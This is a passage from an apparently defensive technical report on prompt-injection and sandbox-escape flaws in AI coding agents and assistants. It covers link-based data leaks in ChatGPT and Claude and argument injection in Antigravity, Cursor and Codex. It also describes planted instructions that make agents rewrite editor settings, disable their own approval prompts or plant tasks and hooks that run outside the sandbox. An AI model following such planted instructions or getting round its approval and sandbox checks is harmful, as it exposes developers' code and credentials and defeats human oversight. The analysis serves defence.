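Removing images did not address the hidden instructions. Mayraz had also used them to make Copilot recommend a malicious package, and to put private code in a link that leaked it when the user clicked. The published accounts of the fix mention neither attack. This may be because GitHub treats injection as a known problem. Under its rules for paying researchers, showing only that untrusted text influences Copilot's answers earns nothing. To be eligible for a reward, a report must show a concrete effect, such as exposing data from another project.

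### Where a request goes and what it carries

A destination check determines whether a program may contact a particular server. CamoLeak's requests passed that check but still leaked the information they carried. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives an everyday example, in which a user asks where to buy a car and receives a link to a search page for London, which reveals to the car site where the user lives. The table extends this example to a site that passes a domain check and one that fails it.

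| Request | Result of the domain check | What the request reveals about the user |
|---|---|---|
| The trusted car site's home page | Allowed | An interest in cars |
| The car site's search page for London | Allowed | Where the user lives |
| One of two pictures on the car site, chosen by whether the user has children | Allowed | Whether the user has children |
| A published article on an unknown blog | Refused | An interest in the article |

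In the third row, neither picture's address contains anything private, and inspecting the two addresses would not reveal a problem. The choice of which picture to request conveys the information. If a program can request any of *n* addresses, one request can convey at most log₂ *n* bits, and *k* requests that arrive in order can convey at most *k* × log₂ *n* bits. With two pictures and one request, that is one bit, or the answer to one yes-or-no question. A domain check limits which addresses are available but usually leaves many. Turning off images reduces *k* to zero, at least for requests that the browser makes to display a reply.

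Many agents also open web pages themselves. A Content Security Policy doesn't restrict these requests, because they come from the AI company's server and not from the user's browser. The company can't disable this feature as easily as GitHub disabled images, since an agent that can't open pages is far less useful. The company therefore needs a rule for deciding which addresses the agent may open.

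### OpenAI's rules for links

ChatGPT's first rules mostly concerned where an address led. Its servers checked whether each address in a reply was safe, and Tenable (2025) found that they always approved links to bing.com. Bing's search results use such links to redirect people to other sites, so an approved link could lead to a site OpenAI had never approved.

OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering the addresses it was given, so it could not add private data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how its researchers got past this rule in September 2025 with much the same idea as CamoLeak. An email supplied ready-made addresses, and ChatGPT leaked data by choosing which ones to open. The requests came from OpenAI's servers while ChatGPT was doing an ordinary task with the user's email, so the user had no chance to see them first. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December. After that, according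 to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), ChatGPT could open a link from an email only if the link was in a well-known public index or the user had typed it into the chat.

OpenAI's January 2026 account of link safety describes a check on whether a link's exact address was already public. A separate program, with no access to anyone's conversations, explores the web and records the addresses it finds. The agent may open a recorded address automatically. For any other address, the agent must look for another site or the user sees a warning that the link may contain information from the conversation. OpenAI did not settle for a list of trusted sites because many respectable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, as Bing did, and a strict list produces so many warnings that users learn to click through them.

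This check helps prevent leaks, because an address that already existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. It also lets agents visit obscure sites that no list of trusted domains would include. The warning is weaker than the automatic check because it relies on the user's judgement. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that users may be shown the information that would be sent and asked to confirm it, which at least gives them something specific to judge.

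Under this rule, the choice between public addresses can still carry information. Johann Rehberger, who described this weakness in 2023, writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that it remains, and that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges it. An attacker now needs pages that OpenAI's crawler has already recorded, which makes the attack harder but not impossible for someone with a large website. Rehberger suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. Either would limit repeated signals but still let some data out. Rehberger had not tested whether OpenAI already did this.

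Rehberger also worries that a company may build a good check and then fail to use it everywhere. OpenAI's 2023 image check was missing from some of its apps, and the 2026 image leak in the Codex desktop app suggests the worry was justified.

### Anthropic's rule for fetching pages

Anthropic used a different test for the tool that opens web pages in Claude's chat. Claude could open an address only if the user had entered it or Claude's search tool had returned it. Like OpenAI's rule, this blocks addresses that the model has composed from private data, and no model has to judge whether a request looks suspicious.

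However, Claude was also allowed to follow links on pages it had already opened. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes how Ayush Paul used this exception in July. Paul built a site whose pages led Claude through a series of links, and the path Claude took revealed the user's name, home city and employer. The attacker's pages supplied the approved addresses, as the hidden comment had done in CamoLeak.

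Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following those links. Users lose more from this than from the removal of images from Copilot Chat, because documentation is often spread over many linked pages. Claude can still open a linked page if a search returns its address or the user enters it.

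## Google Antigravity, Cursor and Codex: checking commands and tool arguments

Rules about web addresses limit where an agent can send data, but a coding agent also writes commands that run on the developer's computer. Between January and July 2026, Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI systems, published ways to bypass the command checks in Cursor, Google's Antigravity and OpenAI's Codex. Pillar concluded that the industry should stop relying on sanitisation and isolate the commands instead.

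### How a tool call becomes a command

An agent can run commands through a shell tool, where the model writes the whole command, or through a native tool, where the model fills in only a few fields and the development tool builds a command from them.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find a file called `report.txt`. The model produces a tool call that names the search tool and gives two arguments, the file name and the folder to search. The development tool puts the name of a search program and these two arguments in a list and passes it to the operating system, which starts the program. The program interprets each item on the list.

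This last step is risky because command-line programs accept options as well as data. An option, which usually starts with a hyphen, changes what the program does, such as making a search case-insensitive. Some programs have options that write files or start other programs. If the model supplies a file name that looks like an option, the program will treat it as one.

*Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, calls this argument injection. RCE stands for remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's computer. Most of the agents Trail of Bits examined start programs directly, without a shell. This blocks tricks that rely on the shell's special characters, but argument injection still works because the program itself interprets the options.

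Developers can check the individual arguments, the assembled command or the running program. Each argument has a known purpose when the development tool receives it, so the tool can apply a narrow rule, such as one for file names. After assembling the command, the tool can compare it with an allowlist or denylist, which also works for commands from a shell tool. While the program runs, a sandbox can limit which files, network addresses and system functions it can reach. The operating system enforces these limits without interpreting the command. By default, Codex's sandbox blocks network access and allows writing only in the workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

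*ToFu* (2026), a study of the boundary between models and their tools, argues that a program must treat a model's tool arguments as untrusted until it uses them. It adds that security checks must account for what each argument represents. For example, a rule for file names does not work for folders or web addresses.

### The Antigravity search tool

Antigravity has a native tool for finding files by name. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, reported that this tool passed the model's search pattern to a search program without checking it. The search program has an option that runs another program on the files it finds, so a pattern written as that option made the search execute code.

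Antigravity also let the agent create files in the workspace without asking. A planted instruction, such as a comment in a source file downloaded from a public project, could make the agent save a script and then run a "search" that executed it, because each action was permitted on its own. In Lisichkin's demonstration the script only opened the calculator, but it could have done anything the developer's account allowed.

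Lisichkin tested the attack with Antigravity's strictest settings, and Secure Mode did not stop it. Secure Mode restricts network access, prevents writing outside the workspace and runs commands in a sandbox, but it applied these limits only to shell commands. Antigravity treated the search tool as a native tool, so it ran the tool before applying any of the limits, even though the tool started a command-line program just as a shell would.

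Lisichkin gives two root causes. Antigravity did not check that the pattern contained only characters that belong in a search pattern, and it did not mark where the options ended and the data began. Pillar reported the flaw on 7 January 2026, Google fixed it on 28 February, and Pillar published its account on 20 April. Lisichkin's timeline does not describe the fix. If Google repaired only the search tool, an attacker could still bypass Secure Mode through another native tool with the same mistake.

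In October 2025, eleven weeks before Pillar reported the flaw to Google, Trail of Bits described the same weakness in the native search tool of a product it did not name.

### Validating arguments and marking the end of options

Many command-line programs accept a marker that means "no more options follow" and treat everything after it as data, whatever the first character. The table shows how a search program might handle an unusual but legitimate file name.

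| Items the search program receives | What the program does |
|---|---|
| `report.txt`, `docs` | Looks in `docs` for a file called `report.txt` |
| `-draft.txt`, `docs` | Tries to read `-draft.txt` as options |
| end-of-options marker, `-draft.txt`, `docs` | Looks in `docs` for a file called `-draft.txt` |

The marker works like a parameterised query, letting the model supply only a value. No classifier has to judge whether the request looks suspicious, and the user loses no functionality.

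Validation is still necessary because the marker only stops data from becoming an option. It would not stop the agent from searching a folder of passwords outside the workspace. A validator can check that the folder is inside the workspace and that the file name contains no unexpected characters. Schema validation alone would not have caught the Antigravity attack, because the hostile pattern was text, as the schema required.

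Both repairs are simple for a tool with a few fields and one job. They are much harder for a shell tool, because the model chooses the program, the options and the data, and often has good reasons to use options.

### Cursor's command allowlist

Many coding agents reduce approval requests with an allowlist of commands they can run without asking. Cursor has one for its Auto-Run Mode, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) describes a flaw that let one command run inside another without approval, which Cursor fixed in version 1.3. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) reports a flaw in how later versions parsed commands, which Cursor fixed in version 2.0.

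*The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a different kind of problem, which Pillar found in Cursor. In addition to the user's allowlist, Cursor used a server that tried to work out whether each command was an executable program. Some commands are built into the shell and are not separate programs. The check did not recognise several of these as commands to control, so Cursor ran them without asking, even if the allowlist was empty.

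Some built-in commands change environment variables, which are named settings that programs read when they start. For instance, a program may use one to decide which other program displays its output. An injected instruction could make the agent change such a setting without the developer knowing. When the developer later approved a familiar command, or the allowlist let it run automatically, that command would start the attacker's program.

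Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, points out that the approval request in this attack showed the developer the real command, which was normally harmless. Reading the request more carefully wouldn't have helped, because an earlier command had already changed what this one would do. Lisichkin also found variants in which the built-in commands wrote files or ran code directly, without any approval.

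The underlying trick comes from research that the security firm Elttam published in 2020. At that time, an attacker usually needed access to the victim's computer to change the settings, and someone with that access had easier ways to do harm. Now a coding agent can make the changes for the attacker after reading a file.

Pillar reported the flaw on 11 August 2025. Cursor called it a "systemic issue" in September and released a fix in January 2026. *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*, a page in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists version 2.3 as the fix and GitHub's severity rating as 7.2 out of 10. Cursor now asks for approval whenever its parser cannot classify a command.

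That is a better default, because the old check allowed anything it did not recognise and so worked like a denylist when users were relying on an allowlist. But the fix does not make a permitted command safe if something else has changed the settings that command reads. Lisichkin warns that predictable allowlists still put users at risk. Cursor now discourages their use, and its documentation describes the allowlist as "best-effort" and "not a security guarantee".

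### Codex and trusted command names

Codex CLI, the terminal version of OpenAI's agent, came with an allowlist of commands classed as safe, which ran outside the sandbox and without a request for approval. The list included several Git commands. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5* (Fogel, 2026) describes how one of them, which normally displays a past code change, could write to a file instead.

Codex checked only the command's name, not the option that told Git to write a file. Fogel, another Pillar researcher, used the command to change the project's Git settings, which can name an outside program for comparing versions of a file. The next time the developer reviewed their changes, Git started the attacker's program with the developer's full permissions.

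Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's reporting service, could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused to follow the planted instruction. Fogel argued that this was no defence, because a model may refuse an instruction nine times and obey it on the tenth. Codex had nothing to stop the command once the model had produced it. OpenAI accepted the report after Pillar sent a video of the attack working.

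Pillar reported this flaw on 7 January 2026, the same day it reported Antigravity's. OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 on 4 February and paid a reward. Pillar published its account on 20 July. *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of the software company Mend.io, notes that the flaw had no CVE.

OpenAI's code change, *fix: unsafe auto-approval of git commands*, shows how much work it takes to check one program's arguments. It added 468 lines, many of them tests. Codex now looks past any general options to find the actual Git command, and asks for approval if the command line overrides Git's settings. For commands that display information, it uses a denylist of five options that could write files or start other programs. For listing branches (separate lines of work in a project), it uses an allowlist and asks about everything else. The change also removed a command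 for checking Rust code from the safe list, perhaps because such a check can run scripts that the project supplies.

OpenAI's *Remove git commands from dangerous command checks* (2026), dated nine days after the fix, dropped a separate list of destructive Git commands but kept the code that decides which Git commands are safe. Rapoport (2026), in *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt*, reports that Codex kept automatically approving commands that point Git at a different folder until version 0.128.0, released on 30 April. The February change had included a test to check that Codex approved one such command.

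OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, records an earlier case of the same mistake with a different program (*CVE-2025-54558*, 2025). Before version 0.9.0, Codex automatically approved a search program even when run with options that should have required approval. OpenAI fixed that case in July 2025, but the Git commands remained on the list for another six months.

### Why the same command can be harmless or harmful

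Fogel sums up the Codex flaw by saying that "Commands aren't inherently safe or dangerous; invocations are." An invocation is a command with its arguments. This distinction explains how the attacker changed the Git settings, but not how the attacker's program started, because the command that started it was an ordinary request to compare files, with no suspicious arguments. The Cursor attack also ended with a normal invocation.

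| What varies | Harmless case | Harmful case | Could the command's full text reveal the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Git displays a past change | Git writes text to a settings file | Yes |
| Configuration | Git compares files itself | The project's settings make Git start another program | No |
| Environment | A program displays its output in the usual way | An altered variable makes it start another program | No |

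Exact matching solves the problem in the first row. Salesforce's coding agent, Agentforce Vibes, lets users approve either one exact command or a command with any arguments, and Salesforce describes the exact option as always safer. That option would have blocked Fogel's first step if the user had approved only the ordinary form of the command, but it would not have stopped the Cursor attack, because the final command's text was exactly what the developer expected.

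Even the full text of a shell command is difficult to interpret, because the shell rewrites parts of it before running it. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for Codex's command rules, Codex splits a simple chain of plain commands, checks each one against the rules and applies the strictest result. If a script uses more complicated features, such as variables or redirected output, Codex does not try to interpret it and treats it as a single command. This prevents a forbidden command from being allowed because it is in the same script as a permitted one. However, the rules match only the start of a command, so a user who permits too short a beginning also permits every option that could follow it.

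Adversa AI's *GuardFall* examined eleven open-source agents in 2026 and found that attackers could exploit the boundary between the agent and the shell in ten of them. The exception was Continue, which parses commands before judging them and blocked or questioned every test attack in its default editor mode.

To judge a command fully, a checker would need to know the arguments, the current folder, the relevant settings files, the environment and how the particular program uses them all. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) recommends setting policy at this level of detail. A developer might manage that for a few simple programs, but even with Git alone, options have proved easy to miss.

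### Isolation instead of sanitisation

Lisichkin argues that sanitisation suits web forms because a visitor has no good reason to type code into a name field, but code is a coding agent's normal output. Lisichkin would therefore abandon allowlists and let agents run any command inside an isolated environment.

Pillar sells a product that tracks what agents write on developers' machines and which other programs use it, so Pillar has a commercial interest in customers distrusting the protection built into their agents. Its evidence is still good, since Google and OpenAI fixed the flaws and paid for the reports. Trail of Bits had independently reached a similar view, ranking sandboxes first, native tools with careful argument handling second and allowlists of command names last.

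The Antigravity case still supports keeping sanitisation, because a strict check on one argument would have stopped the attack before any hostile code ran. A sandbox would have let the script run but limited the damage. The check would also have been a small change, whereas a sandbox can interfere with legitimate work such as downloading a software package.

Every tool needs its own argument check, and one omission can expose the developer's whole account. Google had to remember to check the search tool's arguments in Antigravity, and OpenAI had to anticipate the dangerous options of every program on Codex's list. A sandbox applies the same limits to every tool and program, including those whose options nobody has studied. It also limits the harm in a case like Cursor's, where the final command's arguments contain nothing to reject.

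Antigravity and Codex already had sandboxes, but these failed because Antigravity let its native tools run outside the sandbox and Codex did the same for commands with trusted names. Until version 0.136.0, according to Rapoport, commands that Codex considered safe could read files an administrator had forbidden. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that version 0.150.0 made the sandbox fail closed on Linux and Windows, meaning that a problem with the sandbox blocks a command instead of letting it run unprotected.

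Some exemptions are hard to avoid. An agent may need to download a package or send finished code to a server, and a sandbox that blocks the network blocks both. OpenAI's command rules decide which commands may run outside the sandbox, so they bring back the allowlist that Lisichkin wants to abolish. Fewer commands depend on this allowlist, since most can run inside the sandbox without being checked, but a mistake in it can still give an attacker full access.

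Isolation can also depend on checking an argument. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* describes an earlier Codex flaw in which the sandbox set its boundary from a folder path the model had generated. An attacker who influenced the model could therefore change where it was allowed to write. From version 0.39.0, Codex sets the boundary from the folder where the user started the session, and validates it.

Docker describes what would happen if the Cursor attack ran inside one of its sandboxes. The planted instruction and the attacker's program would still work, but the program could not copy the developer's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, because the key file would be outside the sandbox. The program might still be able to use the key, since Docker forwards login requests so that ordinary work can continue. Network rules would then determine which computers the program could reach.

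Docker's sandboxes also share the developer's workspace by default, so the agent's changes appear in the real project. Adversa AI considers sandboxes a sound defence when the user can throw the workspace away, but developers usually want to keep the work. The project's Git settings are stored in the workspace, so a sandbox that allowed writing throughout it would not have stopped Fogel's command from changing them. In July 2026 Cohen and colleagues published ways to escape isolation in four coding agents. In almost every case, the agent only wrote something that a program outside the sandbox later trusted.

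## Files an agent writes that the editor then acts on

When a developer opens a project folder, or a file in it changes, a code editor may load settings, look for a copy of Python that can run the project, run Git to check for changes, and start tasks such as building the program. Editors gained these features when people wrote nearly all the files that control them. Coding agents now write to the same folders, usually without asking for approval. By saving a file there, an agent can make the editor change a setting, contact a server or start a program. The agent's sandbox and command checks often don't apply, because the editor takes the action.

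### The IDEsaster study

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published a study of more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI coding tools, 24 of them with CVE identifiers. Marzouk called it IDEsaster, after the integrated development environment (IDE), an editor with built-in tools for running and testing code. The affected products included Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot, Roo Code and JetBrains' Junie. Marzouk told The Hacker News that several attacks worked on every product tested, and called this the most surprising result.

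These attacks worked on many AI coding tools because they relied on the editor underneath the agent. Many of the tools build on the same few editors, so one old feature can expose them all. Marzouk attributes this to the companies leaving the editor out of their security planning: "They treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years."

One of the attacks leaks data much as an image in a chat window can. A JSON file, a common format for settings and other structured data, can give the web address of a schema that describes its fields. The editor fetches the schema automatically to point out mistakes and suggest field names. In Marzouk's attack, a planted instruction made the agent read a sensitive file and write a JSON file whose schema address contained the stolen text. When the editor fetched the schema, it sent that text to the attacker's server. Restricting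 images in the chat window would not have stopped this, because the request came from a different part of the editor.

Marzouk also found that the editor could send this request while showing the developer a preview of the change, so the data could leave before the developer had a chance to reject it.

Cursor, Roo Code and Junie each received a CVE for this flaw. GitHub Copilot and Amazon's Kiro also had it but received no CVE, and Anthropic addressed it in Claude Code with a security warning.

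The other main attack overwrites the editor's settings. Some settings specify a program for the editor to run, for example to check code for errors. If an agent changes such a setting to a file containing an attacker's code, the editor will run that file. This works only if the agent can write files without approval, but according to The Hacker News, the tools allowed this by default inside the workspace. The developer didn't have to click anything or even reopen the project.

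### Settings that control the agent itself

GitHub Copilot's version of the settings flaw, CVE-2025-53773, was especially serious because the agent could turn off its own approval requests. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Johann Rehberger reports that Copilot's agent mode wrote changes straight to disk instead of holding them for review. One line in the project's settings file made Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's editor, approve everything Copilot did. This option was experimental, but the standard version of the editor included it. A planted instruction could make Copilot add that line and then run any command without approval.

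Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and released a fix in August. Marzouk and Markus Vervier of Persistent Security had found it independently.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page of public posts about the flaw, includes one from 27 November in which Marzouk reports bypassing the fix. Microsoft fixed the new problem as CVE-2025-64660. According to The Hacker News, this second flaw involved workspace configuration files, which are separate from the ordinary settings file and can override the settings of several project folders at once. Cursor and Roo Code also each have one CVE for the settings file and another for the workspace file. In all three products, protecting one file was not enough because the editor would accept the same kind of setting from another.

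Rehberger had warned Microsoft that there were more such files, including the one that defines a project's tasks. Using several agents in one project created another risk, since one agent could rewrite the list of commands that another may run without asking.

### Files that the sandbox allowed

Four of the seven findings in Pillar Security's July 2026 series depend on files in the workspace. The sandbox let the agent write each file, and a program outside the sandbox later ran it or followed its instructions.

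| Product | What the agent wrote | What acted on it | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A replacement for the project's copy of Python | The Python extension, when it looked for copies of Python | 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Git settings in a folder with an unusual name | The Git extension, when it noticed a new project | 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A command to run at the end of the agent's turn | Cursor itself, when the turn ended | 3.0.0 |
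| Antigravity | A task to run when the project opens | The editor's task runner, when the user reopened the project | None listed by Pillar |

The first flaw arose because Cursor includes Microsoft's Python extension, which searches each project for virtual environments. A virtual environment is a project's own copy of Python with the packages it needs. The extension runs this copy to check its version. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, showed that an agent could replace the copy with an attacker's program, which the extension would then run with the developer's full permissions. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217 Detail* records the flaw for Cursor on macOS.

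Protecting folders with the usual virtual environment names would not have fixed this in Cursor, because the extension recognises an environment by the files inside it. In Lisichkin's tests, the extension ran the planted program from folders whose names suggested cached data and build output.

A rule based on names also failed to protect Git's settings. Cursor's sandbox stopped the agent from changing Git's settings file in its usual place, because that file can name programs for Git to start. But Git lets a project keep its settings in a folder with a different name. In *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, Cohen (2026) describes the mistake as "protecting a filename instead of the thing the filename represented". Cohen created a project with a differently named settings folder from inside the sandbox. Cursor's Git extension detected the project and ran a routine check, and Git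 started the attacker's program.

The third Cursor flaw involved hooks, commands that a tool runs automatically at set moments. Cursor accepted hooks written in Claude Code's format as well as its own. An agent could write a hook in Claude Code's format, and Cursor would run it without the user's approval as soon as the agent finished its turn. Cohen (2026) explains in *The hook was already in the workspace* that developers can easily treat support for another product's files as harmless and concentrate their security checks on their own product's files. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* covers this flaw, which Cursor's advisory rates 8.5 out of 10 for severity.

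Antigravity already blocked its agent from writing to several sensitive files in the editor's settings folder, but not to the task file, which Rehberger had mentioned to Microsoft a year earlier. In *A time bomb in .vscode*, Lisichkin (2026) used a planted instruction to make the agent write a task that would start when the project opened. The instruction also made the agent change a setting so that the editor would not ask before running the task. The agent then told the user to restart Antigravity, a common request from an editor. After the restart, the editor ran the task outside Secure Mode.

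The other three findings have different causes. One is the flaw in Codex's list of safe Git commands. Another is that Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI could pass work to Docker's background service, which ran outside their sandboxes. The last is that Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed anything its rules did not forbid.

### Google's judgement

Cursor fixed its flaws, and OpenAI had already fixed the one in Codex. Google accepted both Antigravity findings but lowered their severity ratings. In a reply that Cohen and colleagues reproduce, Google said the attacks are difficult to carry out because they need social engineering or a developer who trusts a project containing planted instructions.

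The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either flaw, which may be too strong. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, Antigravity 2.1.1 began treating the editor's settings folder as sensitive on 22 June 2026, four weeks before Pillar published. In strict mode, the agent must now get the user's confirmation before it touches that folder. The reply doesn't mention Pillar, but the change would interrupt the task-file attack for strict-mode users who refuse the request.

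Google has a point about any single developer, who may never open a project with planted instructions. The condition is less reassuring across all of Antigravity's users, because developers download strangers' projects every day. Lisichkin notes that the instruction could also sit in the documentation of a package the project uses. An attacker who plants text in a popular package doesn't need to persuade any particular developer. The attack takes effect only when the user reopens the project, but most developers will do that within a day or so.

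### Protecting file paths

The most common remedy is a list of files that an agent may not change without permission. GitHub (2025) added one to Copilot's agent mode in September 2025, with a setting that lets users choose by file name which edits need confirmation. *Permission modes*, the documentation for the data company Snowflake's coding agent, gives a default list that includes editor settings, Git's data, workspace files and several build files. The agent can change most other files freely. Anthropic's Claude Code protects folders used by Git and several editors, as well as its own settings.

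These lists are denylists, and the flaws in Copilot, Cursor and Antigravity show how easily a denylist can miss a file. Lisichkin considers an allowlist of permitted files strictly better, though it would be hard to maintain and would break real work in its first week. Lisichkin also argues that neither kind of list can solve the problem while a program outside the sandbox trusts what the agent writes. The Python flaw supports this, because the harmful file was a program, and a coding agent must be able to write programs.

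A list may also cover only one way of changing a file. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that approval for sensitive edits may not protect against changes made by commands and other tools. In Cohen's attack through hooks, the agent created the hook with a terminal command rather than the file-editing tool. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* therefore recommends a sandbox alongside approval checks. Cursor's Git flaw shows that the sandbox's rule still has to identify the right file.

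NVIDIA recommends a much stricter version, in which an agent can never change its own or the editor's configuration files, even with the user's approval. Only the developer can edit them, by hand. This removes the risk that a user carelessly approves a harmful change, and it would have stopped the agent from switching off Copilot's approval requests. A developer who wants help setting up a build task, however, has to copy the agent's suggestion into the file. That seems a minor inconvenience for files that rarely change, but the rule would be much more burdensome if it covered every build file on Snowflake's list.

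### Controlling the program that runs the file

A company can control what the editor does with a file instead of what the agent writes. For hooks, Cohen suggests that the editor ask for approval just before the command runs and show both the command and the file it came from. Developers can judge that request more easily than a request to edit a settings file, because the effect of the edit may depend on a feature they have never heard of. Asking just before the command runs also catches files that reached the project another way, such as by download.

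Cohen's stronger suggestion is to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's commands. NVIDIA would extend the sandbox to the whole editor and everything it starts. In all four workspace cases, the attacker's program would then have run under the same limits as the agent, so the attacker would have gained little by waiting for the editor to start it.

As with commands, some exemptions would be hard to avoid, since the Git extension may need the developer's login. Companies can instead switch off some automatic features. Lisichkin suggests switching off the automatic search for Python environments, though developers would then have to choose a copy of Python themselves.

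A sandbox around the editor also protects only that editor. NVIDIA points out that a malicious hook in a shared project can affect everyone who downloads a copy. Their editors may have no sandbox, and the file looks like part of the project.

Cohen and colleagues recommend recording which files came from the user, the original project and the agent. An editor could use this record to run the developer's own tasks automatically but prompt for confirmation before running any that the agent wrote. Eclipse Theia's trusted workspaces are a cruder safeguard, because users trust a whole folder without knowing what files the agent will add later.

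Records of who wrote each file are hard to keep accurate, because one file can contain lines from several sources. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem with tracking private data through a project. When its system labelled whole files as sensitive, it raised false alarms in 10% of harmless cases, partly because settings files mix passwords with ordinary values. Tracking individual settings and successive versions of files reduced this to 2%. Authorship warnings might also be uninformative to the developer in a project built mostly by an agent, because nearly every file would carry one.

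### How people respond to approval requests

Several of these remedies rely on the user to approve the agent's actions. Rehberger would ideally have a person approve every file change, and GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* calls confirmation for sensitive tools the "primary defense". Evidence from 2026 suggests that people review such requests poorly when they keep coming.

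Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. A research company hired 1,053 testers who believed they were joining a coding study, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

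The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most approval requests with a classifier. Even so, the catch rate was only 13.6%, so developers could be much more careful with their own code and still miss most attacks. The attacks in this section are also harder to spot than the one in the test. Anyone who read the test's command could see that it was dangerous, whereas a new line in a settings file may look routine.

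In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among careful code reviewers, the figure was 61%. People who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of those who did not), even after the researchers allowed for how much each person used agents. Warning developers about the danger may therefore do little by itself.

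*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of these, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, while 33.6% admitted becoming less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". However, 76.6% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is encouraging for a system that asks only about a few sensitive files, although people may overestimate how careful they are.

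Letting users write rules in advance does not seem to solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with having users approve every action and with having a model decide which actions to pass to them. Of the 18 actions, 7 went beyond the task, and the model correctly passed all 7 to the user. Salerno and colleagues report that the 113 participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far, and that users' own rules blocked fewer of them than either alternative. When writing rules, participants mostly chose to be asked later, which brought back the requests that the rules were meant to replace.

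Approval may work better when the user has something concrete to inspect. Wu and colleagues found that developers who read diffs, which show the changes to each file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including changes to production settings. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections must come from people who wanted a different plan, but they show that users will stop and read when the decision seems worth their time.

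NVIDIA wants a fresh approval for every exception to the sandbox's limits, because an attacker could later exploit permission given for a good reason. Frequent exceptions would worsen approval fatigue, so NVIDIA would let the agent work freely inside the workspace, block the most dangerous actions outright, and ask for approval only for the few that remain.

According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in mid-2026 began in a mode that skips approval requests. In that mode, Claude Code can change even its protected folders without asking. Users and companies can still set rules that deny an action in every mode, including this one.

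Anthropic's classifier has been the default for most individual subscribers and small teams since August 2026. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. It missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed to defeat it. The classifier reviews each action before the agent takes it, so it can stop an attack through a settings file only if it recognises what the editor will later do with that file.

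## A2UI and MCP Apps: restricting the interfaces an agent can present

An approval request is only useful if the user can trust what is on the screen. Agents and their tools now supply some of that content, including forms, buttons, charts and maps. In December 2025 Google introduced a format for such content called A2UI (Agent-to-User Interface), a few weeks after Anthropic, OpenAI and an open-source project proposed another, MCP Apps. A2UI limits what an agent can put on the screen, while MCP Apps lets a tool's developer supply a working web page but confines it to a frame.

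### The trouble with sending HTML

Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) uses a restaurant booking to explain why agents need interfaces. In a text chat, the user has to guess a time, learn that the restaurant is full and ask what else is free. A form with a date picker and a list of free times would avoid most of this. A coding agent could similarly show a chart of test results, or a form for choosing which failing tests to fix.

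An agent can present an interface by writing HTML and JavaScript, which browsers already run, but text planted in an issue could then influence a program running inside the chat window. A sanitiser such as DOMPurify would remove the scripts, but many forms and charts need them to work. *Developer's guide to Gemini Enterprise and A2UI integration* (Wang and Tian, 2026) warns of cross-site scripting and of remote agents, which an app's developers do not control, adding interface elements to the app.

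Developers have traditionally put untrusted HTML in an iframe, which displays one web page inside another. Google considers this heavy and says it complicates security boundaries. Its main concern is agents that pass work to agents at other companies, because the app then has to display an interface from a system its developers have never seen.

### The A2UI catalogue

With A2UI, the agent sends a description of the interface as JSON data, and the client draws it using its own code. Each component has to come from a catalogue, which is the client's allowlist of components and functions. According to A2UI's *Catalogs*, the basic catalogue has 18 components, including text, images, buttons and sliders, and 14 functions for jobs such as formatting a date. Companies can also write their own catalogues. For example, a travel app might add a flight card with a required flight number and an optional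 fare.

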